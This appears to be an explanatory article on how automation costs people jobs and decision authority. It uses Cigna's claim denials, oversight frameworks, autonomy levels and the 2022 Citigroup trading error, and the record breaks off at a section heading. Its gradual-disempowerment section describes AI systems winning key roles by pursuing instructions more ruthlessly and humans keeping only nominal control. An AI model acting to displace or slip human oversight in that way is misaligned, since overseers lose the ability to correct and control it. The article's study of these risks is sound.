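# Labor displacement and loss of decision authority in heavily automated sectors

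## Losing the work and losing the decision

Automation can cause labor displacement, in which fewer people hold a job because machines now do its tasks. It can also cause a loss of decision authority, in which people no longer control what their workplace decides, even if they keep their jobs. Either effect can occur without the other, and both are open questions in sectors that software now largely runs, such as share trading, online advertising and ride-hailing.

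Two hypothetical offices review applications for payment. The first buys software that proposes an outcome for every application. The office keeps all its reviewers, and they approve whatever the software proposes, hundreds of times a day. The second office buys similar software and dismisses most of its reviewers. Those who remain read the results each day, rewrite the software's rules and reverse outcomes they think are wrong. A count of jobs would show a steep fall at the second office and no change at the first, even though people at the first no longer decide anything.

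The second office is hypothetical, but the first has a close counterpart in American health insurance. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

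### Tasks, jobs and decisions

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking a diagnosis code against a list. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Task substitution happens when a machine does a task that a person used to do. Job displacement happens when fewer people work in a role because machines do its tasks. Task substitution often occurs without job displacement. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that an automated review inside an organization can remove hours of work while the organization takes on more projects or moves the freed staff elsewhere. Automation can also leave the difficult monitoring and intervention to people, so a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much labor the remaining cases need.

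Decision authority is the power to set the goal of a process, or to make, stop or change its decisions. Whoever sets the goal chooses the software's objective and the limits on it before any case is handled. A person overrides a system by stopping or changing one of its decisions. This covers both systems where nothing takes effect until a person acts and systems that act first but let a person step in.

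A nominal supervisor has formal authority over a system but lacks the time, information, skill or power to exercise that authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) recounts how organizational economists separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has the right to decide it but, if the reporting is accurate, very little control over the decision.

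Work and authority can each stay with people or leave them, which gives four combinations.

| | People keep the authority | People lose the authority |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the work | A caseworker has software fetch the records, then reads them and decides. | Reviewers stay on the payroll and sign whatever the software proposes. |
| People lose the work | A few remaining staff rewrite the software's rules and reverse its errors. | Software orders, prices and ships a warehouse's stock, and no manager can change its choices in time. |

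The lower left cell fits a long-standing view among human-factors researchers, who dispute the common assumption that more automation means less control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that high levels of computer automation can coexist with high levels of human control. For the lower right cell, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses production and distribution chains that run without people, where a company could transfer most or all managerial discretion to a machine. According to the paper, boards and other human overseers will likely remain essential for as long as humans stay competitive at some of the tasks, including monitoring.

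Ordinary users draw the same distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing 45 kinds of everyday and work tasks to an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps on a person's behalf. Of 2,156 usable written answers, 48.0% described the agent acting on its own, 66.2% assisting or collaborating, and 25.6% both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that execution, collaboration, leadership and authority "need not move together". The scenarios were hypothetical and the respondents already knew AI tools well, so the survey shows what such people would like, not what employers grant their staff.

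The table also does not show who lost authority and who gained it. In the hypothetical second office, the dismissed reviewers lost their say in decisions as well as their wages, while the remaining reviewers now have more power over outcomes than any single reviewer had before.

### How lost work could cost people influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that when an office cuts staff but keeps control of its software, the damage can spread beyond lost income over time. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a decline in human influence over the economy, culture and the state that results from incremental improvements in AI, without an abrupt takeover.

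Large institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because governments and companies cannot run without human labor and thinking. People whom an institution needs can bargain with it, refuse its orders or leave. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that institutions that rely less on people will serve them less well. It adds that AI systems may win key roles partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than people would. An institution that stops serving people well can then lead others to do the same, as powerful industries have swayed governments, and people's loss of influence may become permanent.

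The profile illustrates this with a sequence of events. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its success pushes competitors to do the same. Later, a corporate board tries to act against the advice of its AI, whose business strategy was far better, and the share price plummets. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. In this scenario, the board keeps all its votes but supervises the company in name only.

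Some support for the argument is historical. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, described liberal democracy as an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Resource-rich states offer a present-day comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "resource curse", the hypothesis that such states tend to have worse democracy, development and civil liberties. It also describes the "intelligence curse", which extends the idea to economies where owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies typically have poor records of democratic freedom and a low labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

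This is a correlation, and oil states differ from industrial democracies in much besides their labor share. The pattern may not hold in a country that already has courts, parties and unions when its labor loses value. But rising pay alone is not reassuring. In the same economic analysis, wages can rise while the labor share falls, so people could grow richer and still become easier to ignore.

People can hand over decisions without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people may retain effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, the serious loss comes when none of these offers a realistic way to regain control. The second office can still regain control, but it might not be able to in ten years if everyone who can review an application by hand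 has retired.

### What critics say is missing

Critics object that the argument leaves out the steps between a changed economy and a powerless public. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in them just look on. In practice, people have often resisted automation. English textile workers rose against power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in recent years unions in the creative industries have struck over AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge because their institutions differ, whereas the scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout.

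*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, disputes the economic step. It argues that even if human labor earns nothing, some humans will still own the capital and collect the income from it, and that if AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. It concludes that a small group would likely hold enormous power, and it says there is no concrete account of how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose control of systems that told them the truth. It rates the disempowerment of all humans, in a world where developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this figure is one person's guess after a couple of days with the paper.

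The concept of gradual disempowerment is also unsettled. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, at least for military systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the wider discussion of lost control "diverse and divided".

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a candidate for the missing mechanism. It argues that institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it, while people keep their voting rights and formal authority. The argument is theoretical and looks ahead to about 2049, but its first step resembles what happened at Cigna. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the claims system, told ProPublica that manual review of each rejection would be an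 "administrative hassle", and former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. The doctors could lose influence without anyone wanting that outcome. The example also supports the critics, because control moved from the doctors to the executives behind the list and so stayed with humans.

Shareholders keeping their power may be little comfort to most people, because someone without capital who loses both wages and bargaining power gains nothing from it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees, and finds the argument far more convincing as an account of how most humans could lose power while owners keep it. It also sketches a scenario in which the owners lose power too. In that scenario, some twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, each gains an advantage by handing over more control, and people adopt beliefs that justify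 what they are doing.

Resistance is harder to judge. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they become less effective as machines become able to replace those workers. Voting and lawsuits do not depend on employment in the same way. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organize than those in earlier waves, but he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. It is therefore plausible that losing work would lead to losing influence, but nobody has shown how far this would go before people pushed back.

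A separate objection is that refusing to hand decisions to AI systems could be a mistake if the systems were well aligned and decided better than selfish or incompetent humans. This may be true, but people would need a way to tell whether the systems met those conditions, and a way to take decisions back if they did not.

### Four questions for an automated workplace

None of this establishes what has happened in a particular office or trade, but it helps to ask who sets the goal, who can stop or change a decision, whether they do so, and what happened to employment. The Cigna case shows why each question has to be answered separately.

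At Cigna, company officials set the goal. In 2014 they considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, to the list of procedures for automatic denial. According to estimates in an internal presentation, Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and would save roughly $2.4 million. The presentation also included a warning about "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test, effectively deciding thousands of future claims before any doctor signed a denial.

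Medical directors still had the formal power to approve a claim, and patients could appeal within the company and, under some plans, to an outside reviewer. But one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. He needed two rounds before an outside doctor found, seven months after the test, that it had been medically necessary.

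The effect on employment is the least visible of the four. Cigna kept employing medical directors, so there was no obvious displacement to report. But Muney said that reviewing every rejection by hand would require hiring many more. Much of the labor the system saved may have been in jobs Cigna never created, which a count of layoffs would not include.

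## Classifying who does the work and who decides

Economists, human-factors researchers and legal scholars classify automated work differently because they ask different questions about it. Economists mostly ask which tasks a company gives to machines and how that changes demand for labor. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate technical systems, ask how a person and a machine share control of a process. Legal scholars ask whether anyone was in a position to prevent a bad decision. Cigna's claims system would count as heavily automated under some of these schemes and as subject to human approval under others.

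### Allotting tasks by cost

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task routine if a machine can complete it by following explicit programmed rules, and gave the example of monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to code them. Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check. Machines can now do both, so the boundary has moved a long way since 2003, but the model doesn't depend on where it lies.

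In the model, an economy's output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labor, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labor and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together because the model assumes that computers can fully replace people in routine tasks. Employers use whichever costs less, so a fall in the price of computing pulls down the pay for routine work, and some workers move to nonroutine tasks. Cheaper computing also makes nonroutine work more productive, as when a thorough database search improves a lawyer's research.

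To test the model, Autor and his coauthors combined job descriptions from the American Dictionary of Occupational Titles with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that computerized fastest. By their estimate, the change in tasks can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name, which would not appear in a count of job titles.

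Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed a model in which producers assign each task to labor or capital, whichever costs less. Automation displaces people from existing tasks, while cheaper production and newly created tasks raise the demand for labor.

Neither model has a term for who controls the process. In the equation above, output is the same whether the nonroutine workers direct the computers or take instructions from them. Autor and colleagues list coordinating and managing other people among the tasks that computers make more valuable, but their model treats management as labor that a company buys and does not record what a manager has the right to decide. Task-exposure indices, which score how much of an occupation's work a technology could perform or speed up, also omit decision authority.

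*From Automation to Augmentation* describes two manufacturers with similar workforces and similar spending on AI. At one, the AI's recommendations go to supervisors, who decide whether to act on them, and front-line workers receive instructions. At the other, operators see the recommendations and can override them. The machines might do the same tasks at both companies, but operators have much more authority at the second. Researchers have paid little attention to this difference. Of the 120 papers on human-centered workplaces that the study reviewed, 14 offered direct evidence about decision authority, while 87 dealt with workers' psychological and social conditions.

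### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used version in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
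| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The 2000 paper also divided a process into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. At Cigna, the analysis was highly automated, while the decision stage was at level 5 because a denial needed a doctor's signature.

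The system would have been at level 5 whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the file or 1.2 seconds. The scale describes what the design requires of a person, so it does not distinguish a careful approval from an automatic one. It also leaves out who chose the level and who set the goal. Some human-factors researchers doubt that such scales predict how operators behave. In a response to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

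### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates each level with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan and divides the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks for help only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when a consequential action needs permission. At level 5 the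 user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

The agent has the same model and tools in all five versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. A highly capable agent might have to ask before every action, while a simple one that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised. On this view, employees lose decisions to AI only if someone chooses an arrangement that takes those decisions away, however capable the AI is.

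That choice may not match what workers want. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary.

Other frameworks have begun to build on the five levels, but they do not yet share a vocabulary. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own levels, from AL0 to AL4, and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's five levels with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues. The "consultant" in the earlier scheme is the AI, which acts only when a person calls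 on it, whereas in Feng's scheme the consultant is the user and the agent leads.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, argue that such levels are too coarse, depend on subjective judgment and cannot track a system as it changes. They also distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). A purchasing agent allowed to spend $10,000 would have considerable authority but little autonomy if it consulted a manager before every order.

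Trumpler and colleagues propose replacing the levels with a continuous autonomy score. They tested it in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Greater autonomy helped companies near the producer's end of the chain and harmed those near the customer, so the score did not simply measure how good the agents were.

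In their account, people own the goal at every level of autonomy, while agents increasingly interpret it and break it into tasks. But "people" may cover several parties with different interests. Feng's scheme defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a workplace, that may be a manager, while the employee who has to approve the agent's actions had no say in its goal. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, separate these powers more clearly, arguing that people need both the power to define a system's goals and final authority over crucial choices, such as those that affect life or social justice. An employee could have final authority over such choices without the power to define the system's goals.

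### Approval gates and override switches

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale changes the kind of role the person has. At level 5 the person operates an approval gate, so the system cannot produce its decision without a human contribution. At level 6 the system produces its decision by default, and the person has an override switch with which to prevent or change it. Baum and Laux use these definitions to give exact meanings to "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which other writers often use interchangeably.

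When no reviewer is present, a gate stops every decision and a switch lets every decision through. A company that dismisses half its reviewers at a gate must therefore accept either slower output or less time per case. If it does the same at a switch, output continues at full speed but fewer decisions are corrected. People outside the company may not notice the loss until an error causes visible harm.

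An override switch can work at three different times:

- During operation, a supervisor watches a warehouse's robots and stops one before it does damage.
- After operation, a manager reads the week's logs and changes the settings for future decisions.
- Ahead of operation, a manager sets limits that the system must follow, and can revise them later in light of how it behaves.

A review counts as correction during operation if the decision has not yet taken effect, however much time has passed. This includes a case where software drafts decisions all day and an official reviews them before any letters go out. Baum and Laux also distinguish setting limits ahead of operation from ordinary design, because the limits apply to a particular deployment and someone can revise them while the system is in service. In that respect, setting limits overlaps with goal setting.

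A single machine can combine several of these arrangements, so giving the whole machine one label would be misleading. In one example, an autonomous car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which is a gate. It chooses its own route but lets the driver override it, which is a switch. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person might be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

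A gate may be a weaker form of control than it sounds, because the person at the gate might approve everything without thinking. Baum and Laux use this point to compare two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which readers naturally take to require a person in the decision chain. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. A supervisor who can stop the system and is prepared to do so may protect the public better than an employee who must approve every case.

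Combining the roles is a problem because a person who helps run a process is poorly placed to judge it from outside. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organization, or designing the system to show where an operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Even a separate overseer may lose independence over time. In their example, a clinician supervises an early-warning system in intensive care, and the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger gradually comes to follow the system's predictions.

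### Formal and real authority

Whether a person uses a gate or switch is a separate question, and economists had a theory about it long before AI agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a supervisor (the principal) has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate (the agent) recommends one.

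Each makes an effort to find out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal chooses the project she likes best. If she is uninformed but the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent therefore has real authority in a share of cases equal to

(1 − E) × e

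If neither is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), they do nothing.

Suppose a system makes a proposal in every case, so e = 1. A reviewer has the right to change every decision but examines only one case in ten, so E = 0.1. The system then has real authority in (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, or 90%, of cases. This assumes the reviewer understands every file she opens. If she works out the right answer in only half of them, E falls to 0.05 and the system's share rises to 95%.

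How much this matters depends on how often the reviewer and the system would disagree. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same outcome. If α is 0.95 and the reviewer examines a tenth of cases, she changes 5% of those, or 0.5% of all cases. Another 4.5% of all cases go through even though she would have changed them. A reviewer who examined every case of a better system, with α at 0.995, would also change 0.5% of all cases. The two reviewers would have the same override rate, although the second had real authority over every case and the first over only a tenth.

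The model also explains why a conscientious reviewer might stop checking. The principal puts effort into becoming informed until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost:

(1 − αe) × B = g′(E)

Here B is the value to her of the best project, and g′(E) is the extra effort she needs to become slightly more likely to be informed. For a system that always proposes, the left side becomes (1 − α) × B. If the system improves so that α rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the benefit of extra checking falls by 90%. The reviewer then has good reason to check fewer cases, which makes her less likely to notice when the system goes wrong.

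Overload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole observe that a principal who supervises too many activities loses effective control and approves many projects that are not in her interest. An employer who cuts the number of reviewers but not the caseload reduces E without taking away anyone's formal authority.

When human subordinates are supervised less, they put more effort into finding good projects because they expect to be overruled less often. Software that makes a proposal in every case has no such effort to increase, so an employer who supervises it less saves the cost of checking but gets no extra initiative.

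The model also covers what the paper calls contingent delegation, which is close to an override switch. The agent can start a project without permission, and the principal can stop it later at a cost. She stops it only if she expects to gain more than that cost, so she lets smaller mistakes stand even when she knows about them. A reviewer might likewise let a small mistake stand if issuing a refund takes an hour of paperwork.

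The model fits software imperfectly because its agent is a person with interests of his own, whereas software pursues an objective that somebody gave it. Some of the real authority that the formula assigns to "the system" may therefore belong to the manager or supplier who chose the objective.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer with formal authority and enough time may still be unable to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

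The first is causal power, meaning the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken or their employer ignores their objections. The second is knowledge, which the paper calls epistemic access. The person only has to understand the situation well enough to recognize a risk and know what would reduce it.

The person also needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the person's intentions must fit the role. A racist supervising a university admissions system might have the other three qualities and use them to reverse high rankings for people of color.

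The conditions help explain what makes a supervisor nominal. Cigna's doctors had causal power, since they could refuse to sign, but at their reported pace they could not have known when a refusal was justified. The fourth condition matters because a reviewer with ample time and information may still have little reason to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may leave some errors alone for fear of being unable to justify the change.

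Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three experts in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The groups were small and the setting was a workshop, but the reaction suggests that requiring people to check every case can weaken the motivation they need to check well.

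Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of supervision. They also judge oversight by whether it reduces risk, so a reviewer could meet all four conditions and still have no say in the system's goal.

### One card-fraud system under every scheme

A hypothetical bank uses software to score every card payment from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. If the score is above 90, the software declines the payment within a fraction of a second and blocks the card. It blocks 2,000 cards a day. All the blocks appear in a queue, where analysts can lift them. The analysts open 200 files a day and lift 40 blocks, and the bank replaces the cards that stay blocked.

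The software also proposes closing about 100 accounts a day, and an analyst must sign each proposal before the account closes. The analysts sign every proposal but read only five of the files. A committee of risk managers sets the score threshold each month, under instructions from the bank's executives to minimize fraud losses. The bank once had 60 analysts to review suspicious payments by hand, and now has 20.

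| Scheme | Blocking a card | Closing an account | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | Mostly capital | Capital proposes, labor signs | Labor |
| Ten levels of automation | Level 7 | Level 5 | Not covered |
| Five levels for AI agents, with the analyst as user | No exact match | Level 4, approver | Not covered |
| Gate or switch | Switch, but too late for the first payment | Gate | Correction ahead of operation |
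| Real authority | Software in 90% of cases | Software in 95% of cases | Committee, if it is well informed |
| Four conditions, for the person responsible | Power, but knowledge in one case in ten | Power, but knowledge in one case in twenty | Power, but knowledge of totals more than of single cases |

The schemes differ most clearly on account closures. On the ten-level scale, closing an account is less automated than blocking a card, and it is the only one of the three decisions with an approval gate. By the measure of real authority, however, the analysts have less control over closures than over blocks, because they read a smaller share of the files. The results differ because this measure depends on what the analysts know when they act, while the scale and the gate reflect what the bank's procedure requires.

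Card blocks are hard to classify because one action has several effects. An analyst who lifts a block in the afternoon cannot undo the failure of that morning's payment, but can allow the customer's next one. The five levels for agents do not fit this case well. The analyst has more power than an observer, who can only watch or shut everything down, but the software does not ask for approval as it would at level 4. The classification changes again if the committee counts as the user, because the committee can alter how the whole system behaves.

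The task model explains why the bank needs fewer people to review payments, and a headcount would show that 40 of the 60 analysts' jobs have gone. The explanation and the headcount would be the same if the remaining 20 analysts set the threshold themselves. The four conditions also take incentives into account. Analysts paid by the number of files they closed might have the wrong incentives even in the cases they read. The committee's motives could also be a problem, because an instruction to minimize fraud losses gives little weight to customers whose cards stop working for no good reason.

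Suppose the committee lowered the threshold from 90 to 85 and the software then blocked another 500 cards a day. That decision would affect more than twelve times as many customers as the 40 blocks the analysts lift. The classification would stay the same under both sets of levels, because the software would still act first and inform the analysts afterwards. If the analysts still opened 200 files a day, they would review 8% of the blocks instead of 10%, though their job descriptions and formal powers would not change.

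## Share trading and the Citigroup order of May 2022

A share-trading desk at a large bank has the same parts as the hypothetical fraud department: limits that staff set in advance, warnings that one person can dismiss, and software that runs until somebody stops it. Banks rarely publish how these parts work together, but two British regulators have published an almost minute-by-minute record of one order at Citigroup. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank's software began to sell shares across Europe. The record is in the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises major investment firms.

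### From an instruction to a trade

Citigroup's Delta 1 desk traded products whose price follows that of a share or an index. When a client sells the bank such a product, the bank loses money if the shares fall, so a trader hedges, or offsets that risk, by selling the shares themselves. The client decides what to sell to the bank, and the trader decides how much of the risk to hedge and when.

The trader enters the hedge in an order management system, a program for writing and tracking orders. To sell every stock in an index at once, the trader names the index and enters either a sum of money or a number of index units. The program calculates how many shares of each stock to sell and creates a basket of orders, one for each stock.

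Software then checks the basket against limits on its size. If an order breaks a hard limit, the system cancels it and no trader can overrule the cancellation, though a person chose the limit's value, perhaps years earlier. If an order breaks a soft limit, the system shows a warning and the order goes ahead once the trader dismisses it, so a soft limit is a small approval gate.

The surviving orders go to an execution algorithm, which determines when to sell and in what amounts. The trader picks its strategy from a menu. A common one aims to match the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the average price of the day's trades with large trades counting for more:

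VWAP = (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here p is the price of each trade and v is the number of shares in it. To stay near this average, the algorithm cuts the original "parent" order into "child" orders and sizes them by how much trading usually takes place at each time of day. For a parent order of Q shares, the amount to sell in a given period is

Q × (usual volume in the period ÷ usual volume in the day)

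If the order is to sell 100,000 shares and 12% of a normal day's trading falls in the first hour, the algorithm sells 12,000 shares in that hour, split into smaller "child" orders that nobody approves individually.

Another program, the smart order router, chooses an exchange or other venue for each child order. The exchange's computer then matches the order with a buyer. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

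Before computers matched most trades, people made all of these choices on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. A clerk took the order by telephone and passed it to a floor broker, who walked to the place where that share traded. The broker bargained aloud with other brokers and the specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trade in the share orderly. A broker who thought the price would improve could hold back part of the order.

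| Choice | Electronic desk | Trading floor |
|---|---|---|
| What to sell, and how much | Client and trader | Client and the firm's trader |
| Whether the order is too large | Hard limits, or the trader after a soft warning | Anyone who handles the order |
| When to sell each part | Execution algorithm, under a strategy the trader picked | Floor broker |
| Where to sell it | Smart order router | Floor broker, usually at the one exchange |
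| Price and buyer | Exchange's computer, under the exchange's rules | Brokers and the specialist, by voice |

An electronic trader still chooses what to sell and how much, but no longer handles the timing, venue or price of each small sale. On the trading floor, a very large order took many conversations, and in each one somebody could ask whether the client meant it. Floor brokers did mishear orders, though, and some favored their own accounts.

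### Employment as software took over orders

Many floor jobs disappeared as exchanges closed their trading floors. London's exchange floor emptied within months of October 1986, when new rules and technology moved dealing to screens and telephones. The New York Stock Exchange still has a floor, but computers now match most of its trades.

Total employment in the securities industry did not fall with them. New York City had 201,500 securities jobs in 2024, the highest number in 30 years, and 198,200 in 2025, according to State Comptroller figures in Fortune (2026). The 2025 figure is preliminary, and the comptroller's office expects revisions to turn the decline into modest growth. The office also estimates that the total bonus pool rose 9% in 2025 while the average bonus rose 6% (Real Estate In-Depth, *Average Wall Street Bonus Rose 6% to $246,900 in 2025*, 2026), so more people probably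 shared the pool.

New York's share of American securities jobs fell from about a third in 1990 to 17.9%, as rival centers such as Dallas and Miami built up their financial sectors. The 17.9% share and the city's 2024 headcount imply about 1.1 million securities jobs nationwide. If the country had had that many in 1990, New York would have had around 370,000, nearly twice its 2024 total. National employment therefore almost certainly grew during the decades when algorithms took over order handling.

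The part of the industry closest to trading did shrink in New York. The state's investment banks and securities dealers had 121,800 employees in January 2003 and 106,000 in December 2025, a fall of 13%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026), which republishes official labor statistics. That period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and some of the lost jobs probably moved to other states, so algorithms could explain much of the fall or very little. A wider category, which also covers fund managers, had 240,000 jobs in New York and nearby areas in June 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed.

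None of these totals separates traders from engineers, so a bank that replaced 50 traders with 50 engineers would report the same headcount.

Employment can also stay steady while each trade needs less labor than before. Peck (2026), in *Wall Street on track for record profits*, reports that Wall Street firms made $45.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 51.3% more than a year earlier. Volatile markets and a surge of share issues drove much of the increase. With this much new business, firms can use fewer people for each order and still keep their total staff.

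### How $58 million became $444 billion

May 2, 2022 was a public holiday in Britain, but most continental exchanges were open. A client asked Citigroup to handle a sale of 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. A trader on the Delta 1 desk meant to start hedging the bank's European exposure by selling $58 million of shares.

The spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such a basket was not working, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly in the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, and the system produced a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

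The trader did check the total, but a second fault hid the mistake. The field the trader looked at multiplies the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and clicked to continue. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the other 646 were soft warnings. Only 18 lines were visible at once, so reading the whole list meant scrolling through 39 more screens. The most useful warning should have been the one about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, but the missing price feed had disabled that check too. The warning appeared at the bottom of the list and showed that the system could not find the total.

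The window offered two choices: cancel everything, or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling, so one action dismissed all 646.

The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation window that listed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

This last click makes the case harder to explain as a simple lack of information. The trader had the power to intervene at both windows. The knowledge that Sterz and colleagues also require was buried in the first window, but the second showed the total in a short table. The FCA criticized the first window's design, and a better layout might have helped there. It is less clear that a better layout alone would have prevented the second mistake.

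An earlier incident suggests why the trader might have clicked through. In November 2020, another order on the same desk set off a pop-up, and the trader handling it closed the pop-up and sent the order on. That trader told the bank that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see many harmless warnings have little reason to read the next one, just as Aghion and Tirole's principal has little reason to check an agent who is nearly always right.

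### What the fixed limits stopped

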